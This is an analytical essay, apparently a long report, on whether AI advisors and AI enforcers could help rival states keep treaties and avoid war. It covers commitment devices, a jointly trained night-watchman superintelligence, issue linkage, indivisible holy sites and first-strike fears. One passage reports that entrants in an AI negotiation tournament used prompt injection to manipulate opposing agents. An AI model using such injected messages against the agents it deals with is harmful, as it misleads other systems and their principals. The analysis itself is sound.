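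Glass therefore replaced the code with a short description of each side's policy in plain English, and had a language model read both descriptions and decide what each side would do. This is closer to what governments can learn about each other, which usually comes from investigation rather than from reading code. Glass entered nine policies in a tournament where each side in turn either shared a sum equally or took all of it. The winning policy shared with exactly those that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking came last.

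Conditions favoured cooperation, because a side gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. The winning policy, to share only if the other side would, also does not settle what happens when both sides follow it, since both sharing and both taking are consistent with it. The model selected sharing, but the two descriptions did not require it.

AI systems can also read real code fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked 12 language models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, even with revealing names removed from the code. Newer models would probably do better, but a hostile rival would look for programs that those models misread. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had AI agents write programs for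 repeated games and revise them after seeing their opponents' code. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. But in a simulation of which types of agent would spread, a population of deceivers was as stable as one of cooperators in one of the two games.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six recent models without such devices, and all six chose the selfish option throughout the one-shot games. Contracts and mediators were the most effective ways of getting them to cooperate. Suppose a contract makes an attacker pay its victim 2. In the table above, A then gets 2 by keeping the peace and 1 by attacking, whatever B does. A mediator makes the decisions for any side that lets it. It keeps the peace if both sides join and attacks if only one does, so a side that stays out can't exploit one that joins. In the experiments, software made the payments and carried out the mediator's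 plan, so the results suggest that AI advisors would make good use of an enforcer, but not that they could create one.

### A joint successor or a shared enforcer

Two advisors might make a treaty binding by jointly training a successor to carry it out and giving that successor control of the money or forces the treaty covers. The rivals would then have to trust the training instead of each other's future intentions. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that early writers imagined AIs whose goals fit into a compact formula, so two AIs could merge by combining their formulas. Today's AI systems have no such formula, and the survey suggests that advisors may become good at making commitments only after redesigning themselves to be easier to understand.

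A more limited option is a joint arbitrator that has no weapons and only judges whether each side means what it promises. If several parties of similar ability built it together, none could easily bias it in secret. It would need far more computing power than any of them, but nobody knows how much more. Humans have tens of billions of neurons and still can't predict what a worm with 302 will do. One reader objected that the comparison is poor because scientists know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are. An AI inspecting another AI could have all the weights.

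A shared enforcer would also be able to punish violations. Forethought describes an impartial military that the United States and China would create together, controlled by AI systems bound to a treaty. It argues that a human world police force has never been feasible because any force strong enough to control great powers would also be the most valuable thing for them to capture. A jointly designed AI might in principle be much harder to capture.

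*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher, proposes a US–China treaty centred on a similar enforcer. The night watchman, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences that might overpower it. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would warn Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead, the night watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also keep improving itself so that other countries could safely build more powerful AIs. The two governments would first negotiate its duties, perhaps with regrettable exceptions for cases such as Taiwan, and then watch the training closely enough to rule out a back door.

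Several readers doubted that great powers would agree. One pointed out that the possibility of war shapes today's bargains, so if an enforcer bans war, the outcome depends heavily on what happens when talks fail. Suppose B now holds 70 of the prize in the running example. A can demand at least 50 because it could fight for it. If an enforcer banned war before the two sides had settled, B could refuse to give any of it up, and A would be left with 30. A would therefore block the enforcer until it had a settlement, so the two sides can't set up the enforcer first and settle the dispute later.

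Another reader asked what AI would add, since states could already promise to use nuclear weapons against anyone who broke a treaty. Perhaps they don't because they are unsure what they want to commit to. Powerful states have also rarely deferred to impartial judges, although impartial people exist. The reader did see a possible advantage in an enforcer that would not misuse its powers, for example by using its surveillance for other purposes. That seems right, but this is a narrower advantage than being able to make any promise binding.

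### Could small deals grow into a permanent peace?

The 2026 essay *freeing thucydides*, posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a much more hopeful case. Its title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. The essay credits the central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and describes it as speculative.

Unless AGI lets one state outgrow all the others, the essay argues, every state would gain from a settlement that ended military competition. States have never reached one because any state that disarms has to rely on its neighbours' promises. Within a country, the government punishes people who break contracts, and the American states and the members of the European Union created common authorities over themselves. But rival great powers have never had an institution they would trust with enough force to bind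 them. An AI in control of weapons might come with strong guarantees that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer.

This works only if the AIs can construct such a deal and people trust them. The essay discusses several obstacles. Governments might forbid the AIs to bargain, but leaders could then negotiate directly or use other AIs, unless a country had already bound itself never to make such deals. Enemies who valued each other's losses for their own sake might gain nothing from avoiding war, though the essay considers this case contrived. Verification is a more serious problem. It is hard to predict a model's behaviour from its weights, someone might sabotage a jointly trained AI, and every tool for detecting sabotage needs checking too. The essay argues that the two sides need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative.

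How confident A must be that the enforcer has not been rigged depends on what the enforcer controls. Suppose it would give A a share of the prize worth 62.5, but A fears that B has rigged it to give A nothing. War is worth 50 to A, so A should accept the enforcer if the chance of sabotage is below 20 per cent. If the enforcer also controlled A's armed forces, A could lose far more than the disputed prize. If that further loss were 1,000, A should accept only if the chance of sabotage were below about 1.2 per cent.

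According to the essay, trust would not be a great obstacle. By then, AI systems would be running much of each country's army and economy, so leaders would hear the case for a deal from systems they already relied on. The leaders would only need to prefer the deal to a pre-emptive war, or to being hopelessly outgunned within months.

The settlement could come in stages. The essay predicts that small agreements will lead to larger ones, perhaps very quickly, because states that had found acceptable terms would rather give up force for good than leave those terms open to challenge. Starting small also makes sense in the sabotage example, because A can accept a much less certain enforcer when less depends on it. But each larger agreement needs a better-tested enforcer, so the process could stop early.

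One reader replied that as the stakes rise, states may find the risk of losing without an agreement intolerable and go to war before they reach one. The reader wanted the essay to compare how fast AI improves cooperation with how fast it increases the danger that one side takes everything. The essay acknowledges that rapid change usually makes commitment problems worse, but says higher stakes should put more pressure on governments to negotiate. It also says that an enforcer could be slow to build, check and learn to trust, and that one state might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. This is a serious weakness, because pressure to negotiate doesn't make an enforcer any quicker to build. In the five-period example, A has to decide whether to attack before B pulls ahead at the end of the first period, so an enforcer that took two periods to build would come too late to stop the war.

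### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

Forethought argues that rivals should consider making a deal early, while neither knows which would win a race for superintelligence. It compares such a deal to insurance, which people can buy only before their house burns down.

In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that both value each tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. An even gamble between 1 and 10,000 is therefore as good as a guaranteed 100. An agreement to share equally would give each side 5,000, or 50 times that guaranteed amount.

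Once each side has enough to match its gamble, the rest of the 10,000 is the gain from making a deal. This gain shrinks as the race becomes more one-sided:

| Leader's chance of winning the race | Gain from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Both sides would accept an equal split as long as each had at least about an 8 per cent chance of winning. Waiting for more information reduces the gain from settling, on average. If the odds are even today and next year's results will give one side a 90 per cent chance, waiting until then will cut the gain from 98 to 60 per cent, whichever side is ahead. A side that is already ahead may want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

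The argument depends on both governments preferring a safe share to a gamble. A government that valued every unit equally would think an even chance of winning 10,000 was worth about 5,000, the same as the deal. It would still gain by avoiding a war, but it would gain nothing from the insurance.

Forethought gives another reason for sharing, one that doesn't depend on what either government wants. A single ruler who controlled everything could impose one set of values on everyone, and people would have no way to leave. If two systems survived, there would be some comparison and competition between them.

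The main obstacle is enforcement, because a state with a decisive advantage would have little reason to keep its word. One reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the paper, commented that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by breaking the deal once. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked on a similar principle by limiting defences, which kept both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation. However, a state might still develop a decisive technology in secret. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal could be enforced, but is "more hopeful than not".

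Forethought also worries that leaders might commit themselves before they understand what they are giving up. A treaty could reduce this danger by covering only resources that people could use within, say, 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent would prove. But a time limit may lead both sides to race to be stronger when the talks reopen, and the first deal may collapse. Other safeguards are a cap on the share of future resources that anyone can commit, and a clause that cancels the deal if a future AI that both sides agreed on finds that one side badly misjudged the terms, given what that side could have known when it signed. Forethought most favors power-sharing between states, but thinks it would also be the hardest kind of deal to achieve.

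### Promises that lead to war

A device that can commit B to paying can also commit B to refusing. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to compromise. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve or crash.

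In the running example, B would rather let A have up to 75 than fight. If A first binds itself to fight unless it gets at least 74, B can have 26 by giving way or 25 by fighting, so B's loyal advisor recommends giving way. If B first binds itself to concede no more than 51, A accepts because it expects only 50 from war. Each side therefore gets 23 more by binding itself first than it would if its rival did so first.

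This gives both of them a reason to hurry. But a commitment works only if the rival learns of it while still free to give way. Suppose A binds itself to take at least 70 just as B binds itself to take at least 40. Their demands total 110, but there is only 100 to divide, so they fight. Each demand was reasonable by itself, because it left the other side with more than it could expect from war. An advisor that took longer to think might have seen the danger, but the rival might also have committed first, leaving the advisor's side to give way.

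In 1982, the economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's idea into a formal theory of failed bargaining. In his model, both sides may try to bind themselves at the same time, without knowing whether either attempt will hold. Talks can then break down even if each side knows exactly what the other wants.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose A tries to bind itself to demanding 70 and B to demanding 40, and each attempt holds 30 per cent of the time. If only one holds, the other side gives way. If neither holds, they settle on 65 for A and 35 for B. When B is trying to bind itself, A averages 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 70 = 64 if its own attempt holds, and 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 65 = 63.5 if it doesn't, so A should try. For B, the averages are 35.5 and 33.5, so B should try too. Both attempts hold 9 per cent of the time, which leads to war. Both sides do worse on average than if neither could bind itself.

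With AI, attempts to bind oneself might hold every time. A should then bind itself only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is less than one in three, and B should bind itself only if it thinks the chance that A will is less than one in two. If A puts the chance at 30 per cent and B puts it at 40 per cent, both bind themselves and war is certain. But if B can see that A has already bound itself, B gives way and there is no war.

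Binding commitments also make extortion easier. Suppose A could wreck a port, but A would lose 10 and B would lose 40. A has nothing to gain from wrecking it, so B can ignore a threat to do so. If A bound itself to wreck the port unless B paid 30, B would be better off paying than losing 40.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives a reason to think AI would help promises more than threats. The other side usually has to help examine a complicated commitment to confirm that it is real. A trading partner will gladly help, but the target of a threat can refuse to look. The survey makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats and need little explaining. This is a large exception for rival states, because "we will fight for anything less than 70" is a very simple commitment. Also, refusing to look protects B only if A expects the refusal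 before binding itself.

### Making incompatible commitments less dangerous

A could insist on 70 unless B had also bound itself to something incompatible, in which case the two sides would use a second bargaining procedure. If that failed, they could go on to a third. Clifton suggests such a hierarchy as a way to reduce the danger. Each side must be able to read the other's commitments, and their second procedures must be compatible, or the same conflict will return at the next level. The second procedure also can't be too generous. If neither side lost anything by failing at the first stage, both could safely begin with extreme demands.

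Clifton also mentions a method by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for bargainers who disagree about what is fair. Suppose B thinks A should get 62.5, but A insists on 70. If B accepts with probability 0.625 and otherwise fights, A averages 0.625 × 70 + 0.375 × 50 = 62.5, so it gains nothing by insisting on 70. B should accept slightly less often than that, so that A loses by insisting. War is less likely than if B always refused, but the chance is still more than one in three if A doesn't back down. B must also be able to show A in advance that it will follow the rule.

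Surrogate goals are the extra, harmless goals mentioned earlier, which give rivals something else to threaten. Clifton's example is a threat to run a computer simulation of clouds. B would build its AI to treat this threat exactly as it treats the threat to the port. A would then have reason to threaten to run the simulation instead, because running it costs less than an attack and the threat should bring in the same 30. If the threat failed and A carried it out, the port would survive.

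For this to work, A has to believe that B's AI will pay as readily to stop the simulation as to save the port. B's leaders know the simulation is harmless, so they would be tempted to overrule the AI and refuse to pay. If A expects this, it will go back to threatening the port. B therefore has to hand the decision to the AI permanently and prove to A that it has done so. The AI must also continue to respond to real threats as before, or B could end up paying more often.

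A surrogate goal is one of the safe Pareto improvements described earlier, which leave both sides better off. Another kind replaces the war. Suppose A and B agree that if their demands turn out to be incompatible, they will draw lots for the whole prize, with a 60 per cent chance that A wins.

However, B now has less reason to compromise. If A has bound itself to 70, B gets 30 by giving way and an average of 40 by standing firm, so an advisor that considers only the draw will never give way. To prevent this, both advisors must bargain as though failure still meant a real war. Each side must be able to check that the other's advisor is doing so, and both sides must honour the draw. Clifton notes that the version by the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer relies on strong abilities to make commitments and disclose information, which rivals may lack at first.

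Until they have those abilities, governments could be more careful about what they let their advisors commit to. Clifton proposes a manual for the people who supervise these systems on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to discourage. This needs no new technology, but a government that told its advisor to wait would risk its rival committing first.

### Who would be bound?

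A treaty between two governments also affects the people they rule, who may have no say in it. The essay *freeing thucydides* warns that a settlement would serve whoever held power when it was made. If the AIs were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the great powers could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

The two leaders might agree most easily on a treaty clause telling the enforcer to protect both of them from being overthrown. Each would welcome it, and neither would have to give the other any territory in return. Advisors that served the leaders personally would recommend it. Until now, rulers have depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey them. An AI enforcer with its own weapons would make such refusals much less dangerous to them.

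The night-watchman essay says its AI should prevent rulers from using AI to entrench themselves in this way. But one reader asked what the watchman would do if a state started killing a regional ethnic group and the group tried to secede. If the watchman kept foreign armies out, it would protect the government doing the killing. If it could intervene or let others do so, it would be taking sides in countries' internal conflicts, and many governments would refuse to sign a treaty that allowed this.

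The essay suggests that the watchman's rules could be amended by a consensus of the major powers, without naming the United States or China, since neither may still be important in a century. An entrenched leader of any major power could still block a change. Treaties have usually been easier to escape than such rules would be. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands outside Europe between them. Another reader noted that the two countries often renegotiated the treaty and almost everyone else ignored it. An enforcer that nobody could resist might have kept that division in place for centuries.

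Giving citizens a way out would protect them, but it would also weaken the promise to the rival. Suppose that B's treaty with A lets a newly elected government withdraw after the first period. If that happened, A would have received 60 and could expect only 110 more, for a total of 170 instead of 300. A would still choose the treaty over war if it thought the chance of withdrawal was below about 8 per cent. If B instead gave A 100 in the first period and 50 in each of the others, the total would still be 300, but A could accept a chance of withdrawal of up to about 11 per cent.

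## Could AI find settlements that human negotiators miss?

In the running example, both governments can already work out that any settlement between 50 and 75 is better than war, so an AI that suggested a split of 62 to 38 would tell them nothing new. As Fearon argued, we need to explain why they fail to agree on a settlement.

80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests that AI negotiation tools could find agreements that people would otherwise miss, perhaps by simulating thousands of hours of talks and testing a vast number of deals before proposing one. Such a search has nothing to find if the dispute is over a single prize that the two sides can divide however they like. But most disputes involve several issues, and each side usually cares more about some of them than the other side does. Some deals are then much better for both sides than others, and negotiators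 can easily miss the best ones.

### Trading one issue for another

Suppose the prize is a port and a pipeline. A values the port at 80 and the pipeline at 20, while B values them at 30 and 70. Each side values the pair at 100, as before, and the winner of a war would take both, so war is still worth 50 to A and 25 to B.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Each side gets half of the port and half of the pipeline | 50 | 50 |
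| A gets the port and B gets the pipeline | 80 | 70 |
| A gets the pipeline and B gets the port | 20 | 30 |
| War | 50 | 25 |

If the two governments negotiate over the port and the pipeline separately, they may well split each in half, which gives A no more than it expects from war. If they settle both disputes in one deal, A can take the port and B the pipeline, and both do much better. Political scientists call this issue linkage. Peace is then worth 75 more than war to the two of them together, up from 25 when they divided everything in the same proportion.

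The trade also widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. The most A could get before B preferred war rises from 75 to 93, and the most B could get before A preferred war rises from 50 to 81.

If a negotiator knows how much each side values everything, finding such a trade may not take much intelligence. Even with 30 issues, a clerk could rank them by how much more A cares about each one than B does, then give A the top of the list and B the bottom. The search becomes hard when the issues affect each other, as when the port is worth little without the railway that serves it. An AI's speed would help most here, because there are more than a billion ways to divide 30 issues between two sides.

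Learning what each side values is harder, because both have reason to lie. Suppose a mediator always proposes the efficient deal that gives both sides the same payoff. If both tell the truth, A gets ten-elevenths of the port, B gets the rest and the whole pipeline, and the deal is worth about 73 to each. Now suppose B claims to value the port at 70 and the pipeline at 30. Because the pipeline now appears to be worth less to B, the mediator gives B a third of the port as well. B's true payoff rises to 80 and A's falls to 53, which is still enough to keep A from fighting.

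If A lies in the same way, by claiming to value the port at 30 and the pipeline at 70, the mediator gives each side the thing it wants less. That deal is worth only 20 to A, so A would rather fight. Fearon mentions a similar explanation by the political scientist James Morrow, who blamed private information for many failures to link issues. A more powerful search would not correct false answers, so the two sides would need some way to check each other's claims, or advisors that both could trust to be honest.

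### Why larger gains discourage risky demands

Linkage can also prevent wars that start because one side demands too much. In the earlier example, B would lose either 5 or 30 by fighting. A could safely demand 65, or it could demand 90 and risk a war that would leave it with 50. Demanding 90 was better for A on average if it thought the chance that B would lose 30 was above 0.375.

Suppose a linked deal, perhaps on trade or fishing, gives A an extra 20 from any peaceful settlement. The safe demand is then worth 85 to A, and the risky one is worth 110 if B accepts. War is still worth 50. If h is the chance that B's costs are high, the risky demand is better only when 110h + 50(1 − h) is more than 85, so h must be above about 0.58. At even odds, the risky demand averages 80, so A makes the safe one. The chance of war falls from one-half to zero, although A has learned nothing more about B.

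A gives up the chance of an extra 25 from B in either case, but a refusal now leaves A 35 worse off than the safe demand would, instead of 15.

It doesn't matter much which side receives the extra 20. If B receives it, B has more to lose by fighting, so A can raise its safe demand from 65 to 85. Either way, the gain has to depend on peace, because the fishing deal would not make A more cautious if A could keep fishing in the same waters during a war.

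An AI that found such gains could prevent some wars without revealing anyone's secrets. But the gains may have to be large. If A thinks B's costs are equally likely to be high or low, an extra 10 is enough to stop A from taking the risk. If A is 80 per cent sure that B's costs are high, it takes an extra 85, which is nearly as much as the original prize.

Larger gains do less to solve commitment problems. In the five-period example, A attacked because peace was worth at most 210 to it and war was worth 290. Suppose a linked deal would bring A an extra 20 in every period of peace. Once B became stronger, it could take a larger share of the disputed income, again leaving A only just willing to keep the peace. A would therefore keep the extra 20 only in the first period, so peace would be worth at most 230, still less than war.

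A clever package also cannot satisfy a rival whose demands the other side would rather fight than meet. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the example of Britain before the Second World War. During the 1930s, Britain and France offered Germany larger and larger concessions to try to satisfy it. Britain finally went to war because it had become increasingly sure what Hitler wanted and was unwilling to give him a free hand in eastern Europe. A better forecast of his aims might have led Britain to fight sooner.

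### Dividing what cannot be divided

An AI might also help with indivisible stakes. Suppose A and B both claim a sacred hill, each side values it at 100, and neither wants half. War is again worth 50 to A and 25 to B. Three of the remedies that Fearon suggested would work like this:

- **Payment.** A takes the hill and gives B something worth between 25 and 50.
- **Taking turns.** A controls the hill for three years in every five, which is worth 60 to A and 40 to B if both care equally about every year.
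- **A lottery.** A gets the hill with probability 0.6 and B gets it otherwise, which is also worth 60 and 40 on average.

States have often traded territory for money. Fearon notes that European princes bought, sold and divided land before the age of nationalism. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley considered buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Modern leaders find such trades harder, partly because of how voters and nationalist movements react. A better negotiator can't remove that obstacle just by thinking of a different trade.

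The lottery is the most general of the three, because it works even if the two sides have nothing else to trade. War over an indivisible good already resembles a lottery, except that fighting destroys part of the good's value. In Powell's version, A wins the good with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of its value, so war is worth p(1 − d) to A. A lottery with the same odds is worth p. B gains in the same way, so both sides prefer the lottery however small d is. Even leaders who love to gamble prefer it, since it gives them the same gamble without the destruction.

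Whoever loses the draw gets nothing but could still fight a war, which is worth 50 to A and 25 to B. The loser would therefore rather fight than accept the result, and since both sides can foresee this, neither has much reason to hold the draw. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which both parties may prefer arbitration to an expensive lawsuit, but only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

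He concludes that indivisible stakes are not a separate cause of war. Deals that both sides prefer to fighting always exist, and the problem is that the two sides can't commit to them. That leaves only private information and commitment problems from Fearon's list.

The draw could enforce itself if winning it also brought a large military advantage, but few hills offer enough protection for that. Suppose the winner occupies the hill before the loser can attack. If A won the draw, B would accept the result only if holding the hill raised A's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to at least 0.85. If B won, A would accept the result only if A's chance fell to 0.1 or less.

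A consolation payment would also work. If A wins the draw, it can keep B from fighting by giving B something worth at least 25, and if B wins, it can keep A from fighting by giving A something worth 50. But if the two sides can make such payments, they don't need the draw, because A can buy out B's claim.

Taking turns has a similar weakness, because the side holding the hill may refuse to leave when its turn ends. Designing a fair draw or a timetable is easy, so AI would add little there. An AI could help more by enforcing the result, if both sides trusted it with enough power to do so.

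### Why some places seem indivisible

Jerusalem is a well-known example of a stake that looks impossible to divide. The hill in its Old City that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif is sacred to both. Segal (2005), in *The Sovereignty Belongs to God Option for the Temple Mount/Haram al-Sharif*, argued from opinion polls that neither Israeli nor Palestinian leaders could politically accept the other side's exclusive sovereignty over the hill or the Old City. A lasting arrangement would have to avoid naming one side as the sole owner, for example by declaring that sovereignty belongs to God.

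Human negotiators have had plenty of ideas. By the early 2000s, people had drawn up more than 65 plans for Jerusalem, including joint sovereignty, suspended sovereignty and control by an international religious council. At the Camp David summit of July 2000, the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, proposed dividing much of the city. According to ECF's *Camp David Summit*, the Palestinians would have had sovereignty over the outlying Palestinian neighbourhoods and the Christian and Muslim Quarters of the Old City. Israel would have kept the inner Palestinian neighbourhoods and the Jewish and Armenian Quarters. It would also have controlled the Temple Mount, or Haram al-Sharif, with Palestinian "custodianship".

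One inventive proposal may even have done harm. American mediators reportedly suggested a version of the divine sovereignty idea in three layers, with God sovereign above the hill, the Palestinians on its surface and Israel underneath. Many Palestinians already feared that Israel was digging under the al-Aqsa mosque on the hill, and Israelis worried about the safety of Jews praying at the wall below. An AI asked for original ways to split a hill could easily have produced this plan. To see why it would fail, the AI would have needed to understand what each side suspected the other of planning.

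Researchers disagree about where indivisibility comes from. Ron Hassner traces it to worshippers' belief that people can't divide or exchange a holy place. *Uncommon Ground* (Goddard 2006) traces it to how political leaders justify their claims. They choose arguments that will win them support, and some of these arguments make it impossible to recognise the other side's claim as legitimate. Negotiators then arrive with demands that can't both be met, and the territory looks indivisible. Goddard argues that this happened in Ulster, where politicians were competing for support over Irish self-rule, and that it was not inevitable.

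Her later book, *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy*, compares Ulster with Jerusalem. In the late 1990s both conflicts seemed to be moving towards a settlement. After 1998, Northern Ireland became increasingly peaceful, while riots at the Temple Mount in 2000 grew into years of violence that killed thousands. The contrast shows that a territory can stop looking indivisible. But the conflicts differed in many other ways, so two cases can't show how much of the difference came from the arguments leaders used.

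If Goddard is right, an advisor would be most useful long before the talks. It could warn a leader that a popular slogan about an eternal and undivided capital would later make compromise very difficult. But a loyal advisor might also recommend the slogan because it makes compromise difficult. A leader who can't give way may get better terms, just as A could gain by binding itself to demand 74. If the advisors on both sides recommend this, they could make a divisible stake indivisible.

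Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, distinguishes sacred land from sacred sites and objects. Sosis accepts that places with clear boundaries, such as temples, are generally indivisible. But people's idea of a holy land is more abstract and may bear little resemblance to the disputed territory, so believers can keep the idea whole while their government gives up some of the land. From 1972, successive Israeli governments declared that Gaza was eternally united with Israel. Israel transferred the government of Gaza to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed the Israeli settlements there in 2005. Because Israel decided on the 2005 withdrawal alone, it is better evidence that sacred claims can weaken than that negotiators can trade them.

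By this distinction, Barak's plan to divide Jerusalem's neighbourhoods was more realistic than any plan to divide the hill. The political scientist Monica Toft argues that the belief that a place is indivisible is as much of an obstacle as a physical fact, unless the belief is fairly easy to change. She was objecting to the more hopeful view that people who made a place indivisible can make it divisible again. Sosis agrees that such beliefs are hard to change, but thinks beliefs about land are easier to change than beliefs about shrines.

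Sosis also cites research by Jeremy Ginges and colleagues, who found that symbolic concessions with little economic value, such as an apology, matter a great deal in these conflicts. Such concessions may be the most promising thing for an advisor to look for. If A loses 5 by apologizing and B gains 30, the apology does as much for peace as a large payment, and B's leaders may find it easier to defend at home. But an advisor trained mainly on commercial bargaining might keep offering more money instead, even though psychologists have found that sacred values can outweigh economic incentives.

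### Evidence from AI negotiators and mediators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) reports on the largest published tournament of AI negotiators. People from many countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other in more than 120,000 negotiations. Friendly agents reached deals more often. In scenarios with several issues to trade, this helped them create more value and get more of it. When negotiations ended in a deal, though, the more dominant agents usually got the larger share. Some entrants also used prompt injection, slipping instructions into a message to manipulate the AI that reads it.

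The tournament shows that AI agents can find trades between issues, and that their bargaining style affects how often they do. But the agents bargained only with each other, so the tournament doesn't show that they find deals human negotiators would miss. The experiment with coloured chips described earlier is better evidence for that, since groups of people gained more in total when they let an AI trade for them.

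AI has also helped people find common ground on political questions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question of British public policy. The system drafted several statements that the whole group might support, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the best predicted rankings overall. The members criticised this statement, and the system revised it.

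More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views tended to be closer together after the discussion. The most successful statements included the minority's concerns as well as the majority's view. The ability to write such statements would be useful in drafting a treaty preamble or an apology that two hostile publics could both accept.

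Neither setting is much like a dispute that could end in war. If two agents in the tournament failed to reach a deal, neither could take the goods by force. The organisers also told each agent what every outcome was worth to it, whereas a government may not know how much it would give up for a port. People who discuss public policy gain little by lying about their opinions and lose nothing by endorsing a statement, but a government that endorses a border gives up its claim to the land on the other side.

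Casella and colleagues' laboratory test of a computer mediator came closer, because its players had secrets and could choose to fight, but the mediator did not make peace more common. Together, the experiments support using AI to draft proposals and find trades, but they give much less reason to expect AI to settle disputes in which each side is hiding something or might break the deal.

80,000 Hours expects AI tools that improve decision-making to prevent more bad outcomes than they cause. But it considers the field immature and warns that a group with better negotiation tools could use them to gain an unfair strategic advantage.

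### When a larger deal is easier to wreck

Linking issues can also make a deal harder to reach, because more parties may have to consent. A deal on the port alone might need only A and B to agree. If the pipeline crosses another country, that country must agree too, and the companies that run the pipeline, a parliament and the people who live along the route might also have to. If each party is 90 per cent likely to consent and they decide independently, a deal that needs two parties succeeds 81 per cent of the time, but one that needs five succeeds only 59 per cent. Each party that could block the deal can also demand something for its consent, which uses up some of the gains.

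Human negotiators already face this problem. At Camp David, the two sides treated nothing as agreed until they had agreed on everything. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, an Israeli policy institute, says the offers on Jerusalem were made orally through a third party and were conditional on agreement in other areas. This let each side explore concessions without being held to them, but it also meant that neither side was bound by the tentative progress on Jerusalem's neighbourhoods when the summit failed.

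A linked deal can also collapse after both sides sign it. Suppose a treaty has ten terms, each with a 95 per cent chance of surviving the year. If one broken term cancels all the others, the treaty has only a 60 per cent chance of lasting that long. A quarrel over fishing quotas could then reopen the question of who controls the port.

However, the same link can discourage deliberate cheating. After the trade in the table, B might be tempted to seize the port, which is worth 30 to it. But if B would then lose the pipeline, which is worth 70 to it, it has good reason not to. Linkage therefore works best when breaches are easy to recognise and rarely accidental. When breaches are hard to recognise, A and B might do better with several small bundles, each containing one thing that A wants and one that B wants, so that a failure in one doesn't end the others. An AI could search for the smallest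 bundles that still give both sides most of the gains.

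## What happens when crises must be decided at machine speed?

A well-designed deal can still fail if each side would do better by attacking before the other does. The first-strike advantage doesn't have to be as large as in the earlier example. Suppose in the running example A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did. Striking first is worth 75 − 10 = 65 to A and 55 − 15 = 40 to B. Together they would need 105 to leave each other alone, but the prize is worth only 100, so every division gives at least one side a reason to attack. If they split it 62 to 38, A gains 3 by striking first and B gains 2.

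Let p₁ be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and p₂ be A's chance if B does. A needs at least 100p₁ − 10, and B needs at least 100(1 − p₂) − 15. A settlement can satisfy both only if 100(p₁ − p₂) is at most 10 + 15. It therefore fails when the first-strike advantage, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the joint costs of war. It fails here because the advantage is worth 30 and the joint costs are 25.

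A war that starts this way is pre-emptive. Unlike a preventive war, it can happen even if neither side expects its rival to grow stronger. It can also happen when neither side has secrets. If both advisors were perfect forecasters, they would agree on every number above, but at least one would still recommend attacking.

An advisor could help by making its own side harder to surprise. If A dispersed its forces well enough to win with probability 0.52 even when struck first, striking would be worth only 33 to B. The two sides would then need 98 between them, so any share for A between 65 and 67 would keep the peace. But an advisor could also increase the first-strike advantage, for instance by finding a way to disable B's warning systems. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers an extreme case in which new technology would let one side destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could retaliate.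 Some governments might have a reason to attack even before that technology was ready.

### When suspicion is enough

A smaller first-strike advantage leaves room for a deal, but the deal may be fragile. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first, 0.5 if B did, and 0.6 if both attacked at once. The advantage is now worth 20, which is less than the joint costs. If the two sides have agreed to split the prize 62 to 38, their payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

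| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 62, 38 | 40, 35 |
| A strikes | 60, 15 | 50, 25 |

If A is sure that B will wait, A should wait too. But if A thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that B is about to attack, it does better on average by striking. For B, the threshold is about 23 per cent. Each side knows that the other will strike if it becomes frightened enough, so A's fear gives B a reason to be afraid as well, and a false alarm could start a war that neither government wanted.

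### More analysis, but less time to check it

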